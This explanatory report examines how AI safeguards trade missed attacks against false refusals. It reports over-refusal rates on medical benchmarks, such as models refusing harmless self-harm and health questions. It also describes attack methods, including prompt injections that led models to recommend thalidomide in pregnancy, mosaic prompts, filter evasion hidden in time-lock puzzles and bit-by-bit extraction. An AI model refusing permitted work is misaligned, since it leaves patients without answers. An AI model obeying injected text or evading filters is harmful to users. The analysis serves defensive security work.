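Under the researchers' scoring rules, a refusal without an explanation earns only half marks for adequacy, but the system with Llama Guard scored 99.8 out of 100 on that measure. Either the standard refusal included an explanation or the judge didn't follow the rules.

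### How often models refuse legitimate health questions

Published over-refusal rates in medicine range from almost zero to 100%. The lowest come from *HealMed* (2026), a benchmark in nine languages that 23 physicians and other medical experts helped build. Its open-ended part asks ordinary biomedical and consumer health questions. The researchers counted a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

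Four models from OpenAI and Google received 400 questions in each language. Across all languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Together, the models refused 19 times in 14,400 responses.

Fourteen of the 19 refusals were GPT-4o's responses in Swahili and Zulu. It refused 1.5% of the Swahili questions and 2.0% of the Zulu ones, but none in English. The Zulu rate is based on eight refusals, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The newer GPT-5.4 refused no questions in either language.

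Counting refusals would miss most of the problem for Swahili and Zulu speakers. In a partly different group of ten models, a language model judge scored 10.3% of English answers, 47.2% of Swahili answers and 59.7% of Zulu answers below 3 out of 5 overall. Many answers used the wrong medical terms, and some were in the wrong language. The gap was mostly in open-source and medical models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same in both groups of languages. A hospital that chose an open model so that records stay on its own computers could therefore have a low refusal rate and still give these patients poor answers.

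Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much higher refusal rates in *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful health prompts as harmless ones that might still trigger a refusal, and kept 31,920 of the rewrites. On the hardest 1,000, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest refusal rate, at 81.1%. GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%.

The average refusal rate on the hard set was about 42%, largely because of how the prompts were selected. The researchers included a prompt only if at least 10 of the 30 models had refused it, so the average had to be at least 33%. The set is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often a patient would be refused.

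Not every prompt in it is clearly harmless, either. The researchers screened the rewritten prompts with seven guardrails and kept each prompt that at least four classified as harmless. One of the prompts asks for a way to reinterpret the colours in skin images so that they support an "illusory melanocytic story". Fifteen models refused, perhaps because it reads like a request to fake evidence of a skin condition. The researchers count those refusals as mistakes, though a dermatologist might consider them reasonable.

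The counting method may also inflate the refusal rates. Zhang and colleagues searched each response for words typical of refusals, so a reply that begins "I can't diagnose you" and then gives good advice could count as a refusal. If none of the counted refusals were useful, GPT-5 could have given safe, helpful answers to at most about a third of the hard prompts. But the researchers describe its rate of such answers as high, which suggests that some of the counted refusals were useful.

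### Why the rates are compatible

The benchmarks used different questions and counted different things:

| Source | What the model or guardrail received | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | Ordinary health questions in nine languages | An explicit refusal with nothing useful in it | 0–0.44% |
| Li and colleagues | Medical exam questions | A block by an input guardrail | 0.2–7.4% |
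| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless prompts that many models refuse | A reply with words typical of a refusal | 0.1–81.1% |

In two of the tests, o4-mini refused 60.3% of the hard prompts from Zhang and colleagues but only one of *HealMed*'s 3,600 questions. Both results can be right, because a model may answer nearly all ordinary questions and still refuse most of those that resemble attacks. How often the model refuses a real user depends on that user's mix of questions. If 1% of a general practitioner's questions were as difficult as the hard prompts, o4-mini would refuse about 0.6% of that doctor's questions, while for an addiction specialist with 30% such questions, it would refuse about 18%.

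Refusal rates fall in between for a third kind of task, controlling a robot that cares for patients. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports on 72 models that received instructions for such a robot. On average, they refused 11.9% of the benign instructions, but 44 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

In that test, models that refused more benign instructions weren't safer. The rank correlation between the over-refusal rate and the rate of carrying out harmful instructions was −0.099, where 0 means no relationship, and chance could easily explain the difference from 0. OR-Bench, the general over-refusal set, found a strong correlation of 0.878 between safety and over-refusal. The robot result suggests that a hospital, like the developers choosing among general guardrails, may be able to reduce both errors by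 switching models.

### Scores that reward refusing everything

Some medical benchmarks combine both errors into one safety score. Depending on the weights, a useless system can score well.

In *CARES*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled over 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. They disguised many of them, for example by presenting them as fiction or replacing key words with unrelated ones. A model gets 1 point for plainly answering a harmless prompt and 0 for refusing it or replying with caution. It gets 1 point for refusing any harmful prompt and some credit for replying with caution to milder ones.

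A model that refuses every prompt in *CARES* scores 0.75 on average if the four levels are equally common. The best of the 26 models tested, o4-mini, scored 0.71. A high score is therefore no evidence that a model answers patients' questions.

The published results can't fill this gap. The paper reports accuracy (*A*) and F1, and within rounding, the scores for all 26 models fit the formula F1 = 2*A*/(1 + *A*). This formula holds only if no harmless prompt counts as correctly answered. It is unlikely that none of the models plainly answered a single harmless prompt, so the overall results probably cover only the harmful prompts.

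Chen and colleagues report that disguises make harmless prompts look more suspicious to models. This matters for patients who phrase questions unusually, but few would replace half their words with a code. The scoring also counts a helpful answer with a caution as a complete failure on a harmless prompt, although in medicine a caution may be part of a good answer.

The same problem affects a test based on tumour boards, the meetings where specialists decide how to treat a patient's cancer. For *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 artificial lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. The system under test had to label each proposal "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "lacking information". "Partially supported" means that the drug fits the tumour but a specialist should review it first, for instance because the patient is very frail.

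Across eight setups based on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, the models failed to apply this label to between 83.3% and 100% of the 60 cases that needed it. The researchers call this over-refusal, but the models didn't decline to answer, and some errors were too permissive. In the most accurate setup, GPT-4o labelled 31 of the cases supported and 29 unsupported. Wrongly labelling a case supported could expose frail patients to a drug without the necessary review, and wrongly labelling it unsupported could deny patients a suitable treatment.

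Neither problem shows up in the researchers' safety score, which gives credit whenever the system avoids labelling a doubtful proposal "supported", whichever other label it chooses. A system that called every proposal unsupported would score at least 80 out of 100, compared with 76.4 for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. But only 36% of its labels would be right, compared with 67.6% of GPT-4o's.

Ashrafi and colleagues wrote a program that used fixed rules instead of a language model. It mislabelled only 6.7% of the partially supported cases, but they built the rules and the test from the same definitions. When they removed information about five tumour types from the program, its accuracy on the affected cases fell to 47.9%, mostly because it reported a lack of information. This failure is safe, but the specialists would have to do the work themselves.

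The correct label isn't always certain either. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases, a sample the researchers had weighted towards difficult ones. One agreed with the benchmark on all 50 and the other on only 34. The second often thought the available information was enough to decide. A false positive rate measured on such cases depends partly on which doctor sets the answers.

### Prompt injection in medical advice

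All of these tests treat the person asking as the possible attacker, but with prompt injection the patient may be the victim. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open), Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated patients whose messages an attacker had altered before they reached the model.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and ran each one three times on each of three small models, both with and without the attack. This gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. An attack succeeded if the model recommended an unsafe or unsuitable treatment at a set point in the conversation.

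| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) |

The models gave unsafe recommendations in only 4 of the 108 control conversations, so the attack caused nearly all of the other unsafe recommendations. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe recommendation remained two exchanges later, after the patient had asked about safety.

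The researchers then tested one scenario five times on each of three larger models. The attack aimed to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. It succeeded every time against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and four times out of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the 15 control runs produced the recommendation. The models date from 2025, and companies have since released newer ones.

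The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, which shows that it was reliable in that scenario but not how well it would work in others. The 108 attacks in the main experiment cover only 36 combinations of model and scenario, each repeated three times. The paper's totals by level of harm also don't match its list of scenarios. It reports 36 attacks at the highest level, but the list implies 45.

The attacker in the study was also unusually powerful. Someone who can alter a patient's messages on the patient's own device can probably alter the replies too, and then no control on the model's side would protect the patient. The results therefore apply most directly to applications that pass text from other companies' software to the model, where an attacker might control the input but not the output.

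The tests didn't include a separate guardrail, so 94.4% is the attack success rate for models with only their built-in safeguards. A guardrail that looks for harmful requests from patients might not help much, since the patient's own question is innocent. A better control might be ordinary code that checks each recommended drug against the patient's pregnancy status, allergies and other medicines, as in the invented hazard log. This check could still allow thalidomide as a treatment for blood cancer, so it needn't block many legitimate prescriptions.

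### Access to patient records

Limits on access matter more than filter accuracy for preventing leaks of patient data. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend four layers of controls for hospitals. The first checks who the user is and how many requests they send, the second screens the input, the third checks whether the model may take the action it proposes, and the fourth asks a clinician to approve high-impact actions. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how well the layers work together.

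If a hospital's assistant can search all 500,000 of its patient records, one successful injection could expose 500,000 people. Limiting the assistant to the record of the patient whom the clinician is treating would reduce the exposure from the same attack to one person.

The limit would also stop pharmacists from using the assistant to find every patient on a recalled drug. The hospital might solve this by giving a few pharmacists a separate search tool that can't read outside documents, which would remove the most obvious route for injected text.

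Limits on the number of requests can also block legitimate users when they most need the system. An emergency department, for example, sends the most requests during a major accident, and this surge may look like an attack. Goh and colleagues suggest giving essential services priority when demand is high.

They describe clinician approval as the most critical layer. In their example, an assistant prepares changes to a patient's medication, and a clinician must approve them before the record is updated. The protection depends on how carefully clinicians read the changes. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, professional testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Clinicians may do much better because they know their patients and are responsible for them. A hospital should test this by inserting harmless dummy errors before it counts approval as a strong control.

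### False alarms about people in crisis

Some health chatbots try to detect whether a user is at risk of suicide. This differs from deciding whether to answer a question because the system assesses the person. The user may die if the system misses a crisis, while a false alarm can embarrass them, expose something private or teach them not to mention their feelings again.

None of the medical benchmarks above measures these alarms. The closest evidence comes from the harmless prompts about self-harm in Zhang and colleagues' hard set. GPT-5 refused 77.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 36.6% and Qwen-Max refused none. These rates have the same selection problem as the rest of that set, and they measure refusals rather than alarms. But the spread suggests that companies have made very different choices about how to handle self-harm.

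Because such crises are rare, most alarms are likely to be false. If 1 conversation in 1,000 involves someone in immediate danger, a detector that catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 11 false alarms for each correct one.

Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If the chatbot keeps talking and adds a helpline number, 11 unnecessary messages do little harm compared with the benefit of reaching one person in danger. If it ends the conversation, it may cut off someone who had just started to open up. If it alerts the police or a family member, most alerts would concern people who were not in immediate danger, and some could put the user at risk. A developer could use a sensitive threshold for the helpline message and require a trained person to review the conversation before contacting anyone else.

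## Why complete protection cannot be promised

Complete protection here means that no attack succeeds and legitimate users can still get their work done. Without the second condition, a developer could achieve it by switching the application off. In the tests described so far, every control either let some attacks through or faced too few attempts to rule out a success. Four arguments suggest that better controls won't provide complete protection either. They have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

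### One stream of tokens

The first argument concerns how language models process text:

1. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, and computes the next token from all of it.
2. Nothing in that computation stops outside text from affecting the answer in the way an instruction would.
3. Training, tags and warnings make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but don't make it impossible.

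If these premises hold, an attacker can always hope to find some text that works. David C of the NCSC uses them to explain why the fix for SQL injection, which keeps data from running as a command, doesn't work for language models. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the impact.

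His December 2025 post therefore advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools, and to use ordinary code to limit it. If an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the task without a language model. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker's early attempts.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) recommends a simple way to limit the impact of an injection, Meta's "Rule of Two". An agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, access sensitive data, and change or send anything outside. If an assistant reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything, an attacker has no obvious way to leak the files through an injection.

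Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the agent in the company's web browser. It says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent. In one attack, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI has a commercial reason to say its browser is safe, so this admission is more credible than a vendor's claim of success, but it is still a forecast rather than a proof.

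OpenAI hopes to keep reducing the risk by finding attacks first and retraining the agent against them. Charlie Eriksen, a skeptical security researcher, says such testing catches obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

The argument is strong for current models, but it doesn't establish a limit on every future design, because its premises describe present models. Someone might build a model with separate channels for instructions and data, which would make the second premise false. That could solve much of the problem for a task like scoring a CV, where the outside text never needs to direct the model. It would help less when a user asks an agent to install a program by following the instructions that come with it, because the agent then has to take instructions from outside text,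 some of which an attacker may have written. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* makes the related point that syntax marks the boundary between instruction and data in SQL, whereas in ordinary language the boundary depends on context.

### The same request from an attacker and a legitimate user

The second argument doesn't depend on how a model works. A control can only use the information it receives, so if an attacker and a legitimate user can send it the same information, it can't block one and allow the other except by chance.

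Write *P*(*x*) for the share of legitimate requests that take the form *x*, and *Q*(*x*) for the share of attacks that do. Here *x* includes everything the control receives. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the control blocks *x*, which is usually 0 or 1. Summing over all possible requests gives the two error rates:

- false positive rate: *f* = Σ *P*(*x*)*g*(*x*)
- miss rate: *m* = Σ *Q*(*x*)(1 − *g*(*x*)) = 1 − Σ *Q*(*x*)*g*(*x*)

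Adding them gives

*m* + *f* = 1 − Σ *g*(*x*)(*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*))

The control makes this total as small as possible by blocking every request that is more common among attacks than among legitimate requests, and no others. The sum on the right is then *D* = Σ max(*Q*(*x*) − *P*(*x*), 0), which statisticians call the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. So for any control,

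*m* + *f* ≥ 1 − *D*

The right-hand side is the overlap between the distributions. Youden's *J*, which equals 1 − *m* − *f*, can therefore never exceed *D*.

Suppose that 80% of legitimate requests look innocent and 80% of attacks look hostile. The remaining 20% of each overlap, and the control can't tell them apart. Blocking all the ambiguous requests gives a false positive rate of 20% and misses no attacks. Allowing them all gives no false positives but misses 20% of attacks, and blocking half at random gives 10% of each error. If only 100 of a million requests are attacks, blocking the ambiguous ones would stop 20 more attacks but also block 199,980 legitimate requests, so most developers would allow them.

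Attackers can also choose their wording, which makes the developer's position worse. The table compares the first set of attacks with two ways of rewording them, on the assumption that the control can't distinguish requests within a row:

| | Legitimate requests | Attacks at first | Attacks all made ambiguous | Attacks partly disguised as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks innocent | 80% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
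| Could be either | 20% | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Looks hostile | 0% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Lowest possible *m* + *f* | – | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Lowest possible *m* when *f* is 1% | – | 19% | 95% | 49% |

If attackers made every attack ambiguous, a developer who accepts only 1% false positives would miss 95% of attacks instead of 19%. The floor would stay the same, because a developer could still block everything ambiguous. To raise the floor, attackers have to imitate more of what ordinary users send.

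Real attackers can make prompt injections look like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an injected email that reads like a colleague's follow-up about a company restructuring. It worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text usually miss such attacks because detecting them is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

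Another method is to divide a harmful request into harmless ones. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. In their example, an attacker who wants a program that secretly records what someone types asks for its parts in separate conversations. Each part has ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has little reason to block any of them. The attacker must still know how to fit the parts together, so the method helps a competent programmer more than a beginner.

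The best reply to the overlap argument is that a control can use information beyond a request's wording. Suppose verified professionals send 90% of the legitimate ambiguous requests in the original example but only 5% of the ambiguous attacks. A control that allows ambiguous requests from verified accounts and blocks the rest would have a miss rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 2%. The floor on their sum falls from 20% to 3%. Extra information can never raise the floor, because designers can always leave it out.

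A control can stop every attack without blocking legitimate users only if no attacker ever has the same identity, history and wording as some legitimate user. Attackers can steal accounts, and some verified users misuse their own. In prompt injection, the account belongs to an honest user, so the control must instead identify who wrote the outside text.

### Formal results and their assumptions

Several papers prove that certain kinds of protection are impossible. Each proof depends on assumptions that real systems only partly meet, and none gives a miss rate.

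Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A filter therefore can't identify every harmful program a model might write. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and it rules out only a method that works in every case. Virus scanners have the same limit and still catch many viruses.

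Their second result applies to answers of limited length. It assumes that:

- the model can put its answer into any code that the user describes
- the user may know how to decode it, and the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows
- a coded version of a forbidden answer is forbidden too

Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others. Any permitted answer could be a forbidden answer written in some code. The filter can't rule out that the user asked for that code, so it must block the permitted answer too. A filter that meets the third condition perfectly must therefore permit everything or nothing.

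Even if a model were permitted only two answers, a user could extract a forbidden text one bit at a time by letting one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 queries, so a limit on queries, which is not part of the theorem, would be a serious obstacle.

The proof assumes that a filter must block any answer that could contain a coded message, however unlikely the code. A soup recipe could be a weapon recipe in code, but it almost never is, so a practical filter can allow it. The proof also covers only filters that receive the answer without the prompt. The exchange classifier that Anthropic built in response to coded answers receives both, so it may detect the request for a code.

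Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself instead of a separate filter. They treat its output as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. They assume that:

- α is greater than zero, however small
- text from the bad part differs from text from the good part by at least β per sentence on average, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two parts give a sentence)
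- the bad part's average behaviour score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt, on a scale from −1 to 1

Then a prompt exists that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small positive ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt is text typical of the bad part. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the model continues in the same style by roughly *e*^β, or about 150 if β is 5. At that value, if safety training made the bad part a million times rarer, the prompt would need to be less than three sentences longer.

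The researchers suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, based on experiments on Llama models. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers substituted a model they had trained to behave badly. A Llama 2 chat model did change its behaviour after a few such sentences, but the experiments covered agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, not advice on weapons.

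In practice, the theorem means that making a bad answer rare in ordinary use doesn't make it hard for an attacker to produce. The theorem doesn't show what share of real attackers would succeed, and it doesn't apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. It also covers only a model with fixed weights and no separate guardrail, and a guardrail might easily detect several sentences of bad behaviour in a row.

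Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters that use much less computation than the model they protect. Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way to encrypt a message so that anyone without a secret shortcut must do a fixed number of calculations, one after another, to read it. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with such a puzzle.
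2. A text generator writes an innocent-looking prompt, with the encrypted bits in place of the random numbers that normally determine its choice of words.
3. The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request.
4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

For these prompts, *m* + *f* is close to 1 for any sufficiently fast filter, even though a slower one could separate attacks from legitimate requests. The result extends the overlap argument to attacks and legitimate requests that differ in ways a fast filter doesn't have time to detect.

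The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the bits, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Most importantly, Ball and colleagues prove only that a vulnerable model exists, by constructing one, and not that any deployed model would recover the bits. They admit that their model is contrived, but warn that attackers have exploited weaknesses in other systems that once seemed equally artificial. They also prove a similar result for output filters, for which they construct both the model and the measure of harm. That result holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model.

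The conclusion that no external filter can make a model safe goes further than the proofs. Small input classifiers fit the assumptions fairly well, but Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's internal activations, doesn't. Under their assumptions, all three papers rule out a filter or training method that works in every case. They don't rule out a control that stops nearly every attack people actually try.

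### What testing leaves open

The fourth argument is that even if a system had no weaknesses, its developer couldn't show this by attacking it. By the rule of three, *n* attempts without a success still leave an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the success rate. That bound applies only to the version and the kinds of attack tested, and both change.

Developers often change a system because a test has found a weakness. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of attack, the company trains a new version of the agent to resist it. The new version is probably safer, but testers haven't yet tried the old attacks on it, or new ones suited to it. The automated attacker also found strategies that were missing from the company's human testing and outside reports, so a clean result from those sources would have been misleading. Showing that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds would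 take about three million independent attempts without a success. A developer who releases a new version every month would have to repeat those attempts each time or show that the change made no difference.

Thorough testing can be a good reason to use a system, but it supports a promise of low risk, not of complete protection. One could argue that low risk is enough, since no other safety-critical industry waits for proof of zero risk. Medical device makers, for example, may sell a product with a known residual risk if the benefits justify it. Evidence about an old version also remains useful after a small change. A stronger argument for promising complete protection is that developers can sometimes replace testing with proof, which can cover every possible input.

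### Guarantees by design

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It separates control flow, meaning which steps an agent takes, from the untrusted data that those steps handle:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a program for the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
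3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, a second, quarantined model extracts it. That model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where every value came from and checks a security policy before it makes a call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. The agent's program finds the email, extracts the address and sends the notes. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements, the program won't forward them, because it has no such step. But the email could still supply a false address, so a policy might require the user's confirmation before the agent sends anything to an address that came from outside text.

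The guarantee is that outside text can't add a step to the program, although it can affect which planned branch runs, and that every tool call must satisfy the policy. Neither part depends on recognizing an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. This largely answers the argument about one stream of tokens, because the model that plans the actions never receives the outside text.

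The cost is that the agent may complete fewer tasks. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran several such defences with 15 open models on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They also ran their own design, CapLite. The averages were:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
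| No defence | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL completed only about 42% as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack, and about 54% as many under attack. One reason is that its privileged model has to write a working program. The final program failed to run in more than 15% of attempts with eight of the 15 models, including 68% with one model. These results don't show how CaMeL performs with a leading commercial model. Thirteen of the models were small, whereas CaMeL's designers mainly used large ones. Within one family of models, the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9% with the smallest model to 3.3% with the largest.

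Progent has the model write a policy on which tool calls to allow. A bad policy may let an attack through, whereas a bad program that the model writes for CaMeL usually just makes the user's task fail. A developer who adopts a defense with guarantees by design should therefore find out which parts of it a model writes.

CapLite avoids this problem by using fixed rules to derive its policy from the tools' descriptions. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model lists the actions that will change or send something. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount, account or other target. If the user asks for a payment to "my landlord" without giving the account, CapLite has to ask for confirmation. The researchers counted such cases as failures, and these cases made up 8–12% of the total. More failures occurred because the model had left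 a necessary action out of its list.

### What falls outside the proofs

An agent can meet its security guarantee and still harm the user. CapLite doesn't restrict the text of a message, the choice of dates or the final answer. An attacker who can't divert an email meant for Bob may still put a false claim in it or move a meeting to the wrong day. One attack in AgentDojo only tries to make the agent include a particular sentence in its answer. Xu and colleagues left it out of their count of successful attacks because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

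These designs also rely on the user being trustworthy. They don't stop a user from asking for dangerous information, so the overlap argument still applies to jailbreaks.

The guarantees also depend on the policies. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) observes that CaMeL and similar designs enforce rules specified in advance, and asks where those rules come from. If a policy lets an agent send files to anyone in the company, a correct interpreter will let an injection do the same. *SPA* (2026), which proposes another design for agents that remember earlier conversations, makes the same criticism of systems where developers write a separate policy for each tool. It points out that every policy has to be correct and complete.

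*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states such conditions more precisely than most. Its PlanTERS framework compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and permission checks but never obeys outside text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to learn anything that the reference agent would never reveal. For example, if an assistant sends the user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains those times reveals nothing new, but the agent fails the test if an injection obtains a password reset code.

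He proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, as soon as the agent reads any outside text, the permission checks permanently withdraw every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's decisions about when to obey an injection don't depend on the secrets. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result.

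The same framework shows how a small detail can break a control. Suppose a user approves a reply, and the permission check then allows any one message. An injection can use that approval to send private data instead. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the injection can't send anything else, but an attacker who observes the timing may still learn whether the private data matches the reply.

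The proof holds only if the deployed software meets seven conditions. One is that outsiders can't write to any source the agent treats as trusted, which rules out a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations. Another is that the attacker can't observe the agent's internal steps, so displaying an answer must not load an image from the attacker's website. The framework doesn't cover attacks that do damage without leaking anything, or agents whose model chooses each step as it goes.

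An agent can also be secure in this sense without being useful. An agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to that message, and Dongol points out that permission checks denying every call meet the definition automatically. Developers still have to measure how many tasks the agent completes.

Tracking where data came from can make an agent less useful, through a problem security researchers call label creep. Once an agent handles sensitive data, the system labels everything the agent later produces as sensitive, so it may block harmless actions. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this with groups of agents that share work, and measured the fraction of tool calls that carried a sensitive label as a stand-in for lost usefulness.

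Dividing the work among more agents and giving only a few of them the sensitive tools each reduced the spread of labels. But adding agents can create many more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement completely stopped labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models and did not test whether agents finished real tasks.

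*APPA* (2026) describes a system that tries to recover from a blocked action instead of abandoning the task. The paper reports that the system completed between 64.2% and 91% of the work in tests, with no successful attacks in 1,320 attempts. The tasks were different from those used by Xu and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't show which design is more useful. The paper also limits its security result to the policies it tested, and a hospital or school that installed the system would have to write its own policies.

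## From error rates to a risk estimate and a choice of setting

A developer who can't eliminate either kind of error has to decide how much of each to accept. Error rates alone aren't enough to make this decision, because they don't include how common attacks are or how much harm each error does. The simplest way to include both is to estimate the expected loss, which is the average harm per request over many requests.

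### The expected loss formula

With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate,

expected loss per request = *b* × *m* × *H* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *C*

The first part is the cost of missed attacks, and the second is the cost of wrongful blocks. *H* is the average loss from a successful attack, and *C* is the average cost to a legitimate user of one blocked request. Developers can measure some of these terms much better than others:

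- They can measure *f* on a sample of their own traffic.
- They can measure *m* on test attacks, but real attackers may do better or worse.
- They usually guess *b* and *C*.
- They usually guess *H* too, and it may range from one copied homework answer to a death.

A developer who only wants to choose between two guardrails doesn't need to put a price on either kind of error. The ratio *H*/*C*, or how many wrongful blocks are as bad as one successful attack, is enough. If guardrail 1 is the stricter of the two, their expected losses are equal when

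*H*/*C* = [(1 − *b*)/*b*] × (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/(*m*₂ − *m*₁)

Above this ratio, the stricter guardrail is the better choice.

### An example with two medical guardrails

On MedHarm, Li and colleagues' set of harmful medical queries, Llama Guard missed 1.4% of attacks and blocked 7.4% of legitimate questions. OpenAI's moderation model missed 54.0% and blocked 0.2%. If 1% of requests are attacks, Llama Guard is the better choice only if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a wrongful block (the break-even ratio, 99 × 0.072/0.526).

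The developer could also use no guardrail, which means a miss rate of 100% and no false positives. The table gives the break-even ratios for both choices, on the assumption that every missed attack succeeds:

| Share of requests that are attacks | OpenAI's model is better than nothing above | Llama Guard is better than OpenAI's model above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 4.3 | 137 |
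| 0.01% | 43 | 1,370 |

The base rate has the largest effect on the required ratio. A developer who doesn't know whether attacks are 1% or 0.1% of requests can't tell whether the ratio has to exceed 14 or 137. The conflict between the paper's two sets of false positive rates matters much less, since using the appendix's figures would lower these thresholds only to 12 and 120.

The choice of legitimate questions could matter more, because Li and colleagues used exam questions. If Llama Guard blocked 30% of legitimate questions on a palliative care ward and OpenAI's model blocked 1%, the ratio would have to exceed 55, assuming attacks made up 1% of requests and the miss rates were unchanged.

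The plausible size of *H*/*C* depends on the application. In a tutoring application, a successful attack might give one student a full solution, while a wrongful block denies another student an explanation. If these are about equally bad, a guardrail with Llama Guard's error rates would be a better choice than one with the error rates of OpenAI's model only if more than about 12% of requests were attacks. In a health application, a successful attack can do far more harm, but so can a wrongful block, for instance when a parent asks about tablets a child has swallowed.

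### Later layers and repeated attempts

These figures overstate the benefit of the stricter guardrail if later layers of defense stop most of the missed attacks. If a share *s* of missed attacks gets past those layers, the first part of the expected loss becomes *b* × *m* × *s* × *H*, and the break-even ratio is divided by *s*. If the later layers stop 90% of missed attacks, *s* is 0.1, and the ratios of 14 and 137 rise to about 136 and 1,370.

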